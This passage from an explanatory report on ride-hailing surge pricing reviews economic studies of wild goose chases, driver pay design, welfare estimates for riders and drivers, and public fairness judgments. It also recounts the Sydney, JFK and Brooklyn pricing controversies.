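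They also calculated slack, the number of idle drivers divided by the number heading to a pickup. A chase begins when slack falls below a threshold, which is the percentage by which pickup time drops when the number of idle drivers rises 1 percent. In the example, the threshold is 0.5, and slack is about 0.06 at a fare of $20 and 2.75 at $41.50. In Manhattan, the threshold was between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on conditions. Slack was below 0.5 in 11.4 percent of the half-hours and below 0.25 in 1.4 percent. As slack approached 0.5, pickup times and cancellations rose sharply, and riders made most of the cancellations.

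Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because pickups have to be long when few drivers are idle. The fall in trips at a given number of drivers is better evidence, although it comes from observational data rather than an experiment in which Uber changed the fare.

The researchers then used the data to simulate other fares. Lowering the fare 30 percent below its best level cut total surplus by 41 percent, while raising it 30 percent above that level cut surplus by less than 4 percent. A platform that had to charge the same rate at all hours would therefore choose a high one, to avoid chases at the busiest times. The best single rate was higher than the best surge price in all but seven of the hours they studied, so surge pricing made rides cheaper in most hours. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020) estimates that in Houston, too, a uniform price would be higher than the average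 price under surge pricing, and that riders gained from surge pricing while drivers lost a little.

This comparison assumes that a company without surge pricing would raise its ordinary fares. If a regulator banned surge pricing and also held fares at their ordinary level, riders would pay less at busy times but would have the long pickups shown in the $20 row.

### Bringing drivers out and moving them around

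Under a fixed commission, a surge also raises driver pay, which can bring more drivers online. In their simulations, Castillo and colleagues assume that a 10 percent rise in hourly earnings brings about 12 percent more drivers online, a figure based on experiments with drivers' contracts. They expect a smaller response to an unforeseen surge, because drivers at home can't react in a few minutes.

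Drivers who are already out can respond faster. In Houston, Uber updated its multipliers about every two minutes for hexagonal areas a quarter of a mile across. Castillo found that available drivers were more likely to move toward the areas with high multipliers. On average over the whole period, Houston drivers were available 33.5 percent of the time, heading to a pickup 20.6 percent and carrying a rider 45.9 percent.

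Using prices to move drivers has some odd consequences. Garg and Nazerzadeh review models in which the platform does best by turning riders away where drivers are plentiful, so that the drivers go where they are needed. They also describe a model by Besbes and colleagues in which the best prices after a local jump in demand send some drivers away from where demand rose. A sharp boundary between zones also encourages drivers to switch off the app and drive to the other side, which they call chasing the surge.

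### Why a flat bonus works better than a multiplier

A surge multiplier can also make drivers refuse short trips. Suppose drivers ordinarily earn 50 cents per minute of trip time, a surge doubles that rate, and the surge will end in ten minutes. A driver who takes a 10-minute trip now earns $10, then another $10 from 20 minutes of ordinary trips, for a total of $20 in half an hour. A driver who takes a 30-minute trip now earns $30, because the doubled rate applies to the whole trip. A driver who expects a long request soon therefore does better to refuse a short one.

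A flat bonus of $10 per trip fixes this. The short trip now pays $15 and the long one $25, and the driver has earned $25 after half an hour either way. The platform still spends $40 on the two trips.

Garg and Nazerzadeh work this out for a market that switches at random between ordinary and surge periods, where drivers know a trip's length and can refuse it without penalty. They look for pay that is incentive compatible, meaning that a driver who wants the highest long-run earnings accepts every request. Under a multiplier, that driver may refuse short trips during a surge. In ordinary periods the driver may refuse long trips, which could run into the next surge. The pay that removes both temptations has the form

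pay = m × trip length + z × probability that the market has switched by the end of the trip,

with different values of m and z for each kind of period. In one of their examples, surges last 15 minutes on average and ordinary periods an hour. The probability that a trip starting in a surge ends in an ordinary period is then about 27 percent for a 5-minute trip, 57 percent for 15 minutes, 73 percent for 30 and 79 percent for an hour. Because it soon levels off, a flat bonus comes close to the ideal for all but the shortest trips. Uber's switch to flat bonuses drew on this theory.

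To test this in practice, the researchers used 503,383 trips from RideAustin, a nonprofit service in Texas that paid drivers a multiple of the normal fare during surges. For each trip, they found a second driver who was free nearby and compared the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. As the multiplier rose, long trips became more valuable to drivers, but short ones didn't. When the researchers recalculated pay using flat bonuses with the same total cost, short trips at high surge became worth about $15 an hour more. They assumed that drivers would have behaved the same way under flat bonuses. The result therefore shows that the bonuses would have rewarded short trips more fairly relative to long ones, but not how many more requests drivers would have accepted.

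When a surge lasts all day, a multiplier works better than a flat bonus, because a driver who takes a short trip can still earn surge pay afterward. If surges pay far more than ordinary periods, some drivers will turn down ordinary trips to wait for the next surge, no matter how those trips are priced.

### Prices for a whole city and evening

Garg and Nazerzadeh leave out location. Ma, Fang and Parkes (2018) include it in *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*, and illustrate the problem with the last ten minutes of a Super Bowl. An algorithm that prices trips on current demand alone offers a driver at the stadium a trip for at most $20, which takes the driver away just before the crowd comes out. The driver makes at most $5 that evening after costs. A driver who refuses and waits ten minutes gets a $50 trip and makes $25. Refusing also helps riders, since it leaves a car at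 the stadium for someone who values it highly.

Their solution is for the platform to forecast requests and drivers over a period such as the next half hour, then find the assignment of drivers to trips that gives riders the most total value after drivers' costs. The platform sets a price for each combination of origin, destination and departure time, so that no driver could earn more by following a different route. A trip to a quiet suburb pays more to make up for the driver's poor prospects there, and prices near the stadium rise before the game ends. If a driver departs from the plan, the platform replans from the drivers' new positions and charges no penalty.

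Drivers in the same place at the same time can expect equal earnings from then on, so experience at gaming the app no longer raises a driver's income. However, many sets of prices could support the best plan, and the method always picks the one that pays drivers least. Ma and colleagues found that they needed this choice to prove that drivers will accept their trips.

The proof requires the platform to know all requests and drivers in advance. It also requires drivers to have equal costs, no preferred area, and a willingness to work until the end of the planning period. Even then, accepting every trip is a driver's best choice only if the other drivers also accept theirs. The researchers prove that no method with the same economic properties can make accepting every trip the best choice regardless of what other drivers do. Drivers who act together could therefore still gain by declining trips.

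### Choosing the numbers on a surge map

In *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Lyft, study how to choose the bonus for each zone on the drivers' map. Their algorithm predicts how many drivers each possible map would attract, keep from leaving or bring online, matches the resulting drivers with riders, and adjusts the bonuses to maximize the platform's net operating profit.

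Even when a zone is short of drivers, a bonus there benefits the platform only if the extra matches are worth more than the total bonus, which also goes to drivers who would have been matched anyway. Suppose 20 drivers would get trips in a zone without a bonus, and a $1 bonus would bring in two more. The platform would pay $22 in bonuses. If each extra match is worth $8 to the platform, it loses $6 overall and does better to offer no bonus, however long riders wait. If each is worth $15, it comes out $8 ahead.

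In simulated cities, the bonuses raised profit by 62 percent when there was one available driver for every five requests, and by 13 percent when there were six drivers for every five requests. Most of the benefit remained with a limit on how much bonuses could differ between neighboring zones, which also reduces the reward for chasing the surge. The simulations used assumed formulas for how drivers respond, so the percentages may not apply to a real fleet.

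In one result, with 11 available drivers for every 10 requests, a small bonus budget was enough to serve every rider and raised profit by 11 percent. Quadrupling the budget added no trips but raised the profit gain to 17 percent, because the extra drivers allowed more valuable matches. These matches were more valuable partly because pickups were shorter, so riders may benefit too, but the algorithm's objective doesn't measure rider or driver surplus.

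### What the case assumes

The wild goose chase depends on the dispatch rule as well as the fare. It arises when the platform sends a driver as soon as someone requests a ride, however far away the driver is. A platform can instead refuse distant matches or make riders queue until a car is near. Castillo reports that Didi dropped dynamic pricing in favor of queues. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) proposes a dispatch rule with two adjustable matching distances. In the paper's model, this rule removes the chase without changing fares.

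In *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the published version of their work, Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2025) accept that some changes to matching would prevent chases but find that surge pricing performs better. They had earlier argued that riders like to see a car on its way immediately, and that a rider in a queue may open a competitor's app. They had also argued that a price gives the cars to the riders who will pay most for them. That is efficient if willingness to pay reflects how much someone needs the ride, but it also reflects income, which is one reason many riders consider surge pricing unfair.

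Surge pricing increases the supply of drivers only if they receive some of the fare increase. A fixed commission guarantees that they do. If the platform sets fares and pay separately, it can raise fares without raising pay. The higher fare can still discourage enough requests to end a "wild goose chase", in which drivers spend too much time travelling to distant pickups, but it gives drivers no reason to come online or move across town. Making pay incentive compatible, so that drivers have no reason to refuse particular trips, doesn't guarantee that it's fair. In Garg and Nazerzadeh's model, the platform can cut all driver pay by the same percentage and keep it incentive compatible, as long as drivers still earn more than they could elsewhere.

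Above all, the platform must set the price to balance requests with drivers, not to widen its margin. In the example, a fare of $26 ends the chase and produces the most trips. With a 25 percent commission, the platform earns about $1,100 an hour at that fare. At $41.50 it earns about $1,330, but 41 fewer riders travel each hour. Both fares end the chase, and a rider can't tell from the app which one was needed to balance requests with drivers.

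How far a profit-seeking platform would raise prices above the level that maximizes total surplus depends on how easily riders leave. Castillo and colleagues first ran their Manhattan simulation with Cohen and colleagues' estimates of how UberX riders respond to short surges. The multiplier that maximized Uber's revenue was about 2.2, 130 percent above the one that maximized total surplus, and it cut that surplus by 28 percent. Riders have more time to adjust to lasting price changes, so the researchers also ran the simulation with riders twice as responsive. The revenue-maximizing multiplier then fell to 1.2, close to the one that maximized total surplus. Both simulations kept the commission fixed, so they leave out the lower driver pay that separate pricing produced in the example town.

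The number of idle drivers helps show whether a surge is meant to address a shortage. In the Manhattan data, the multiplier very rarely rose above 1 when idle drivers outnumbered those heading to pickups. Uber's surges there followed real shortages, at a time when its share of each fare was fixed. Checking today's fares the same way would require counts of idle and en-route drivers, along with what riders paid and what drivers received.

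## Who gained and lost from surge pricing in field studies

The most detailed estimate of who gains and loses from surge pricing comes from Houston in the spring of 2017. Uber had no ride-hailing rival there, because Lyft had left in 2014 over a background-check ordinance and didn't return until May 2017. Castillo used Uber's records to compare surge pricing with uniform pricing, where fares depend only on distance and duration. In the version that *Econometrica* published in September 2025, surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15 percent of gross revenue. Riders gained 3.57 percent of gross revenue, while drivers lost 0.98 percent and Uber's current profit fell by 0.50 percent. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

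The gains and losses per trip were small. An earlier draft equates 1.59 percent of gross revenue with 19 cents a trip, which implies gross revenue of about $12 a trip. At that average, the published figures work out to a gain of about 43 cents a trip for riders and losses of about 12 cents for drivers and 6 cents for Uber.

### Simulating Houston without surge

Houston had surge pricing throughout the study, so Castillo had to simulate the city without it, and describes the method in the October 2020 draft. The data cover about half a million UberX trips from central Houston over 24 days, with the positions of drivers and riders every few seconds. They also include people who opened the app, saw a fare and didn't request a ride.

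Uber's algorithm calculated an exact multiplier and then rounded it to the nearest tenth, so two riders in almost identical conditions could see different fares. Comparing how often these riders requested a ride shows that price had a small effect: on average, a 10 percent higher fare cut requests by about 1.8 percent. To measure the effect of waiting, Castillo compared riders in the same place and the same two-minute period whose nearest cars happened to be at different distances, for example because one driver had to go around the block. On average, riders valued avoiding a minute of waiting at $2.63, several times what a typical Houston worker earns in a minute.

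People respond more to a lasting price change than to a brief one. To estimate how riders respond, Castillo used a one-week experiment with 177,349 people in five Latin American cities, in which Uber offered some of them discounts of 10 or 20 percent. Each 10 percent cut in price raised the number of trips by about 6 percent. Castillo took the estimate for drivers from an experiment with Uber drivers in Boston. Neither experiment took place in Houston, so Castillo also ran the simulation with a wide range of other values.

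It is hardest to know what Uber would charge without surge pricing. The October 2020 draft assumes that Uber would choose the uniform price that is best for riders, which is 1.253 times the standard fare at all hours. The price is that high because a low one would cause "wild goose chases" at busy times, with drivers travelling long distances to pick up riders. With surge pricing, 78 percent of riders saw no increase when they opened the app.

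The result for drivers depends heavily on this assumption. Castillo also compared surge pricing with a uniform price equal to the average price under surge pricing. Against that price, surge raised total welfare by about 6.4 percent of gross revenue, and drivers and Uber gained slightly along with riders. Drivers lose in the main comparison only because surge pricing lets Uber charge less on average. On these estimates, a city's ban on surge pricing would hurt drivers if it held fares at their old average, but help them a little if it let Uber raise its ordinary fares.

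Riders gain more than drivers for two other reasons. Surge pricing saves drivers about five times as much time per trip as it saves riders, but an hour of a driver's time is worth only what the driver can earn in it, which in Houston was slightly more than the minimum wage. Surge pricing also gives scarce cars to the riders who will pay most for them, instead of to the nearest riders. Drivers don't benefit from this, because in the model every rider's trip is worth the same to them.

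### Four versions of the same estimate

The estimated effect changed considerably as Castillo revised the paper. The first row of the table comes from the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019).

| Version | Total welfare | Riders | Drivers | Uber's current profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | +3.66% | +6.52% | −1.63% | −1.18% |
| January 2020 | +3.53% | +6.97% | −1.97% | −1.42% |
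| October 2020 | +1.59% | +5.25% | −1.81% | −1.77% |
| September 2025, published | +2.15% | +3.57% | −0.98% | −0.50% |

All figures are percentages of gross revenue. The parts don't add up exactly to the total; in the two 2020 drafts, the difference is lost sales tax.

In the January 2020 draft, Castillo assumed that Uber was maximizing a weighted sum of its own profit, rider surplus and driver surplus, and chose the weights that best explained Uber's actual prices. That draft also assumed that all riders respond to prices in the same way, while the October 2020 draft let the response vary with income and other traits. Riders gain and drivers lose in all four versions, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The direction still isn't certain for drivers, because they and Uber came out somewhat ahead under surge pricing when Castillo assumed that riders respond more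 strongly to lasting price changes.

*Econometrica* checked the data and code, using a simplified version because the full code takes so much computing power. Other researchers can't repeat the whole analysis because some of the data are confidential, and the public files replace them with synthetic data. Castillo wasn't an Uber employee but relied on Uber for the data and thanked several of its staff for their help.

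The Houston results also come from a city with one platform. In a city with two, a rider who sees a surge can check the other app, and many drivers work for both companies. Castillo says the data can't show how a second platform would change the results. Ming and colleagues, who studied Didi in China, found that riders, drivers and the platform all benefited from surge pricing, although riders could lose at times. As Castillo points out, they had no data on waiting times and didn't model differences between neighborhoods, so they could only partly account for the time drivers lose reaching riders.

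### Why Uber gave up current profit

Castillo estimates that Uber would have made more short-run profit in 2017 from a high uniform price than from the surge pricing it used, and more still by keeping surge pricing and scaling up every multiplier. In the October 2020 draft, profit and driver surplus both rise with the average multiplier across the whole range Castillo simulated. Rider surplus peaks almost exactly at the price level Uber chose. Total welfare peaks at a higher price level, with an average multiplier of 1.35 to 1.4.

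Castillo's explanation is that Uber cared about long-run profit and believed that satisfied riders would keep coming back. That fits a company still losing money while it expanded. But Castillo inferred this objective from the prices, and the inference depends on how riders respond to lasting price changes. The one-week experiment put the price elasticity of demand at 0.63. A seller facing an elasticity below 1 takes in more money by raising its price, so the model was almost bound to find that Uber could earn more by charging more. Over a year, people can buy a car or move closer to work, so the most profitable price may be lower than it looks over a few weeks.

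If Castillo is right, riders did well in Houston partly because of the company's business strategy. A company that needed profit sooner could have used the same algorithm with every multiplier scaled up.

### What UberX was worth to riders

People arguing about surge pricing often cite a much larger figure from Cohen and colleagues, who estimated that UberX riders received about $1.60 in surplus for each dollar they spent, or $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. Those numbers measure the value of having UberX at all, and the researchers used surge pricing only as a source of data.

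The researchers used nearly 50 million sessions from Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco in the first 24 weeks of 2015. Like Castillo, they compared riders whose exact multipliers were almost the same but were rounded to different values. A rider at 1.249 saw 1.2, while one at 1.251 saw 1.3. They found that a 10 percent higher fare cut requests by 4 to 6 percent in most cases. Castillo suggests that the response was weaker in Houston because people there had fewer other ways to travel.

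They then added up the surplus in steps. Riders who paid the standard fare paid $13.30 on average, and they would still have taken 104 million of those trips at 1.2 times the fare. Each of those trips was therefore worth at least 20 percent, or $2.66, more than its price, for a total of about $277 million. The researchers repeated the calculation from 1.2 to 1.3 times the fare and so on up to 4.8, and assumed that nobody would pay more than 4.9 times the standard fare. They did the same for riders who had paid surge prices. The total was $2.88 billion for the four cities, which they scaled up to $6.76 billion for the country.

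The estimate makes a cautious assumption about demand beyond the top of the scale. If demand there behaved as it did just below that point, the total would be 34 percent higher. On the other hand, the estimate describes how riders react to a price at one moment. It implies that riders would lose about $18 million if Uber unexpectedly stopped working for a day. They would lose less per day if Uber closed for good, because they would find substitutes and other companies would move in. Two of the five authors, Peter Cohen and Jonathan Hall, worked for Uber.

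Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, estimated a lower consumer surplus for Uber and Lyft in New York, 72 cents per dollar spent. Their model lets riders switch to taxis and public transit. They attribute 64 percent of the welfare gains to dynamic pricing. If those gains are the riders' 72 cents, dynamic pricing would account for about 46 cents per dollar, more than ten times what Castillo found for riders in Houston. The cities, years and models all differ, so the gap has no single obvious reason, but it is a reason not to treat any one of these numbers as the value of surge pricing. For China, the review *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation* cites an estimate by Ming and colleagues of $13.25 billion in rider surplus from ride-hailing in 2024.

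Cohen and colleagues also left out the effects on everyone else. Kevin Roth, a transportation economist at the University of California, Irvine, told CityLab (2016) that congestion from extra Uber cars could offset a significant part of the riders' gain. CityLab pointed out that the benefits could also exceed the estimate if Uber helped people give up their cars and use transit more.

### A concert and a broken algorithm

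*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, examines two nights in New York, one when surge pricing worked and one when it failed. On the first, March 21, 2015, up to four times as many people as usual opened the app near Madison Square Garden after an Ariana Grande concert ended. The surge multiplier varied between 1 and 1.8 for 75 minutes, and the number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level. Requests grew much less than app openings because many people saw the price and waited or left some other way. Riders who requested a car got one in 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a trip didn't fall.

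Drivers earned $3,520 from trips that began near the arena during those 75 minutes. The researchers calculated that the same trips at standard fares would have paid them $3,078, or 13 percent less.

On the second night, New Year's Eve, a technical fault shut down surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes from 1:24 a.m., and the multiplier near Madison Square Garden fell from 2.7 to 1. A few riders got cheap trips. Then the available cars ran out, waiting times rose sharply and most people who asked for a ride didn't get one.

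Hall, Kendrick and Nosko say they can't prove that surge pricing brought the extra drivers to the concert, since those drivers may have known when it would end and come for the easy pickups. They also picked this concert because it resembled New Year's Eve. The outage is better evidence, since it happened by accident while demand was high. But the same fault stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working, so the researchers could only guess that drivers had left. And 26 minutes without surge pricing on the busiest night of the year is weak evidence about a city that never has it, where Uber would set different ordinary fares and people would plan around them.

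Jonathan Hall and Cory Kendrick worked for Uber. Chris Nosko, then at the University of Chicago, received internal data from the company but no payment.

### Drivers' hours and movements

M. Keith Chen and Michael Sheldon used Uber's data in *Dynamic Pricing in a Labor Market* (2015) to test whether drivers work more when pay is high, which economists have long debated. They found that drivers worked more when earnings were high and extended their sessions when prices surged. Some studies of taxi drivers had suggested instead that drivers aim for a certain income each day and go home once they reach it, in which case surge pricing would shorten their shifts just when riders needed them. Both researchers had worked at Uber.

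Castillo found that surge pricing had no significant effect on the length of drivers' shifts in Houston. A surge was also a poor guide to a driver's later earnings. Current multipliers explained only about 15 percent of the unexpected changes in multipliers more than ten minutes ahead. Nearly all drivers who worked in central Houston started their shifts outside it, so a surge had often changed by the time a driver who saw it from home could arrive.

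There's more agreement that surge pricing moves drivers who are already working. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver Partners*, used a fault that hid the surge map from drivers with iPhones but not from those with Android phones. They concluded that seeing the map explained 10 to 60 percent of drivers' decisions about where to go, and raised revenue on surged trips by up to 70 percent. Castillo compared the two studies' estimates for a driver equally likely to head for any of four places. If earnings in one of them rise by $3, the chance that the driver goes there rises from 25 percent to about 30 percent on Castillo's estimates and about 27 percent on Lu and colleagues'.

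Drivers who can see the map may earn some of their extra revenue from trips that drivers without it would have taken. The comparison doesn't show that the map would raise earnings on surged trips by 70 percent for drivers as a group.

### Which drivers come out ahead

Surge pricing shifts income toward drivers who can choose their hours. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing’s Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* describes a quasi-experiment in two Chinese cities by Wei Miao of University College London and four colleagues, who studied a pricing change they hadn't assigned at random. Surge pricing could raise drivers' income overall, but part-time drivers gained the most and full-time drivers the least. South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, which names the cities as Guangzhou and Shenzhen, says surge pricing discouraged full-time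 drivers and lowered their earnings.

The Houston results suggest why full-time drivers can lose from surge pricing. Fares and hourly earnings were higher at busy times than they would have been under a uniform price, and lower the rest of the time. Part-time drivers can choose busy times, such as Friday evening, while someone driving 50 hours a week has to work many of the slow hours too. The pattern is more credible because studies in China and Texas both found it, using different methods. An average across all drivers can therefore hide a loss for those who depend most on the work.

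Higher fares may not raise hourly earnings for long. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) studied changes in UberX's standard fare in 36 US cities from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber raised or cut the fare at different times in different cities. After an increase, drivers earned more per hour at first. Then more drivers worked, and they worked longer hours, while riders took fewer trips. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings were back near their old level.

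The main effects of a 10 percent fare increase nearly cancel out. Utilization, which here excludes the drive to the pickup, fell by about 7 percent, and the average surge multiplier fell by about 2 percent because shortages became rarer. Multiplying the three changes gives

1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 ≈ 1.00.

The researchers' direct estimate was a 0.7 percent rise in drivers' hourly earnings, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Riders' waits fell by about 6 percent, but that didn't make up for the higher price. The researchers conclude that fare increases left riders worse off and drivers slightly better off.

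These are gross earnings, and a driver without a passenger can save fuel by driving slowly or parking. Even so, much of the gain from a higher fare was offset by more waiting time, spread among more drivers. Something similar probably happens with surges that drivers can predict. Cohen and colleagues noticed that surge was less common at busy times than one might expect, because drivers had learned when to turn up.

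Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, and Horton's spouse had been both. Their research contract gave nobody the right to review the paper before publication.

### What outsiders could see

Most of this evidence relies on data that Uber chose to share. A company can decide which questions researchers get data for, even if it doesn't influence their findings. Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson at Northeastern University collected their own data for *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015). For four weeks they ran 43 simulated copies of the rider app across midtown Manhattan and downtown San Francisco, and recorded the cars, waiting times and surge multipliers each one showed.

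In the audit, a surge strongly reduced demand in the area around it but brought in few extra cars. This result is less favorable to surge pricing than the one from the Madison Square Garden concert, where the number of drivers doubled. The two results may be compatible, since drivers can anticipate a big concert, while most surges in the audit lasted only minutes. Castillo and Lu and colleagues also found that surges attract drivers, but they estimated that a moderate surge has only a modest effect on the direction a driver takes.

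In the audit, the researchers couldn't see ride requests, so they estimated demand from cars that disappeared from the map, though a car could also disappear because its driver had logged off. As outsiders, they could check how surge pricing behaved, but they couldn't calculate anyone's surplus because they had no data on what riders would have paid or what drivers earned. Only researchers with Uber's data could estimate who gained from surge pricing.

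### Whose gains count for more

Surplus measures a benefit by what people would pay for it, and richer people can pay more. Suppose two people want the only available car. A consultant would pay $60 to reach a meeting on time, and a cleaner would pay $25 to avoid missing a shift. Giving the car to the consultant instead of the cleaner raises total surplus by $35, even if missing the shift would harm the cleaner far more than being late would harm the consultant. The gain that Castillo attributes to better allocation of trips under surge pricing comes from exchanges like this one.

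In Houston, high-income riders were less sensitive to price and valued their time more, and they gained the most from surge pricing when Castillo held the average fare fixed. Low-income riders gained the most in the main comparison, but only because the uniform fare would have been higher. The finding that surge pricing helps poorer riders therefore depends on the same assumption about Uber's uniform price as the finding that it hurts drivers. Castillo had no data on riders' actual incomes and used the median income of the neighborhood where each rider seemed to live. Castillo could not infer a neighborhood for people who seldom used the app.

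Adding up surplus also treats a dollar lost by a driver as equal to a dollar gained by a rider. Drivers in Houston earned little more than the minimum wage, and Castillo says even a small loss might be a concern for them. By the published estimates, drivers' losses would outweigh riders' gains if a driver's dollar counted four times as much as a rider's (4 × 0.98 = 3.92, against 3.57), but not if it counted three times as much.

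Driver surplus also leaves out what the work is like. In the model, two drivers with the same net earnings and the same alternatives are equally well off, even if one spent the shift in heavy traffic or had to keep watching the surge map. Castillo thinks critics may be right that surge pricing forces drivers to plan their work around it.

Most of these results also come from a pay system that Uber has since replaced in most US markets. In Houston in 2017, Uber kept a $2.30 booking fee and 24 to 28 percent of the rest of the fare, so drivers automatically received about three-quarters of any surge. Cohen and colleagues' data are from 2015, and the fare changes that Hall, Horton and Knoepfle studied took place before upfront pricing was widespread. When Uber sets driver pay separately from rider fares, drivers get no automatic share of a surge, so these studies can't show who gains from surges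 under the current system.

The split of fares between the platform and drivers can easily matter more to drivers than surge pricing did. Castillo's published estimate of drivers' loss from surge pricing is 0.98 percent of gross revenue. With trips and fares unchanged, drivers would lose about as much if the platform's take rate (its share of gross revenue before insurance and other costs) rose by one percentage point.

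## Why riders judge surge prices unfair

Riders as a group benefited from surge pricing in every version of Castillo's Houston estimates, yet many riders consider it unfair. To judge fairness, people mostly compare a fare with the usual fare, rather than with the most they would have paid, and ask what justifies the difference.

### The snow-shovel question

The classic evidence on these judgments comes from *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986). The researchers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985 and asked them to judge the fairness of things a shop, landlord or employer might do. In one question, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked, 82 percent called this unfair. The table compares that answer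 with others from the same surveys.

| What the seller does | Called it unfair |
|---|---|
| Raises snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
| Pays 30 cents more for each lettuce in a shortage and charges 30 cents more | 21% |
| Raises the price of peanut butter already in stock because the wholesale price has gone up | 79% |
| Has the only Red Delicious apples in town, bought at the normal cost, and charges 25 percent more | 63% |
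| Auctions a single popular doll to customers the week before Christmas | 74% |
| Holds the same auction but gives the proceeds to UNICEF | 21% |
| Adds $40 a month to a tenant's rent on learning that the tenant has taken a job nearby | 91% |

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the pattern to a principle they call dual entitlement. Customers feel entitled to a reference price, usually the posted price or the last one they paid, and accept that the seller is entitled to its usual profit. So they accept a seller passing on the whole of a cost increase, even when that hurts the buyer. Three-quarters of people accepted a landlord raising the rent to cover higher costs when the tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move. But customers consider it unfair for a seller to use a shortage to make more than its usual profit at their expense. The snowstorm didn't raise the store's costs, so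 the additional $5 was all extra profit.

The researchers reported these opinions without endorsing them, and they asked about small shops in two Canadian cities. Later surveys reviewed in *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (2019) found similar opinions elsewhere. In a survey of 307 Dutch people, respondents considered price increases fair when costs had risen but not when demand had. Among 72 students in Florida, 69 percent objected to a price rise after an ordinary increase in demand, and 86 percent objected when hardship had caused the extra demand.

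Reference prices can change. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people treat a price as a reference because it is normal, not because it is just, and that terms they first resent can become normal. Surge pricing may be partway through this change. Consumer Reports says Americans have grown used to paying more for flights, hotels and concerts at busy times, but find it frustrating.

### Three ways to spend a surge

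Under dual entitlement, the fairness of a surge depends on who gets the extra money. In the earlier example of a 1.6 multiplier with a 25 percent commission, the rider pays $9.60 more, of which the driver gets $7.20 and the platform gets $2.40.

If the higher pay brings out drivers who would otherwise have stayed home, the driver's extra $7.20 resembles the grocer's more expensive lettuce, and most people would let the platform pass it on. The remaining $2.40 is harder to classify. The platform still keeps 25 percent of the fare, and *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* argues that customers tolerate higher prices after a cost increase if the markup stays the same. In dollars, though, the platform earns 60 percent more from the trip. Drivers who were already on the road also get surge pay, although their costs haven't changed. That is closer to the peanut butter example, but riders may mind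 less when the money goes to a driver than when it goes to a company.

If a surge brings no extra drivers and only decides who gets the existing cars, it is almost exactly the case in the snow-shovel question. The option of taking the bus doesn't answer the objection, because most people judged the apple seller unfair even though every store had plenty of other apples. The comparison doesn't hold in a wild goose chase, because a higher fare then lets the same drivers complete more trips, and none of the 1986 questions described a price rise that let sellers serve more customers.

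A surge breaks the rule most clearly when it widens the platform's margin, and there is some evidence that this happens. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collects trip data from drivers. By the paper's measure, the platform most often kept about 39 percent of the fare during surges and 27 percent at other times. The drivers thought 21 percent would be fair. The gap suggests that riders can't assume the driver gets the usual share of a surge fare, although the surge itself may not be the cause, since surge trips may differ from other trips in length or location.

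### Sydney, JFK and Brooklyn

On December 15, 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. Uber's fares reportedly quadrupled as people hurried to leave the area (CNNMoney, 2014). Uber's Sydney office first defended the increase on Twitter as a way to bring out more drivers, KQED reported. After an outcry, the company offered free rides out of the area and refunds of up to 200 Australian dollars.

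Eight days later, Uber published *An Apology* (Curran, 2014). Uber said that surge pricing had started automatically when requests exceeded the supply of cars, and that not stopping it at once was "the wrong decision". It had refunded all the resulting surge fares and was working on a worldwide policy for emergencies. It had already promised to cap emergency prices in the United States, after an agreement with New York's attorney general that July.

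Uber's algorithm raised fares during the siege without anyone deciding that it should, though many critics believed the company had set out to profit from it. Uber's staff did know about the increase and publicly defended it before reversing it, so the critics were right that people at the company were responsible for the fares staying high.

Uber faced a backlash in January 2017 after it turned surge pricing off. On January 28, protesters gathered at New York's JFK airport to oppose President Trump's restrictions on travelers from several Muslim-majority countries. A taxi drivers' group called a one-hour stoppage at the airport from 6 p.m. At 7:36 p.m., Uber announced on Twitter that it had turned off surge pricing there. *Uber Responds to Rage over Alleged ‘Strikebreaking’ During Immigration Protests* (Morris, 2017) reported that critics accused Uber of undermining the strike or trying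 to profit from it. Within a week, more than 200,000 customers had deleted their accounts, according to New York Times reporting cited in *200,000 Users Have Left Uber in the #DeleteUber Protest* (Shen, 2017).

Uber said it wanted to avoid profiting from the protest. The announcement came after the stoppage had officially ended, but In These Times' *Taxi Workers Strike Over Muslim Ban* pointed out that there were still no taxis around and the protests were growing. A blog post by Errata Security (2017) argued that the critics had the economics backward because surge pricing would have drawn more drivers to the airport and hurt the strike more. This is plausible, since there is evidence that surges move drivers who are already working, though normal fares would also have attracted more riders. Many who deleted the app were also angry that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, sat on a panel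 advising Trump. Uber responded by making accounts easier to delete, Fortune (2017) reported, and offered financial help to drivers affected by the travel restrictions.

On April 12, 2022, a shooting at a Brooklyn subway station injured 16 people, and the public received emergency alerts to avoid the area. Uber's and Lyft's algorithms raised fares nearby as people tried to leave. Both companies then switched off surge pricing in the neighborhood, according to *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022). Uber also capped prices across the city and promised refunds, while Lyft said it was adjusting fares for some riders who had paid the higher prices.

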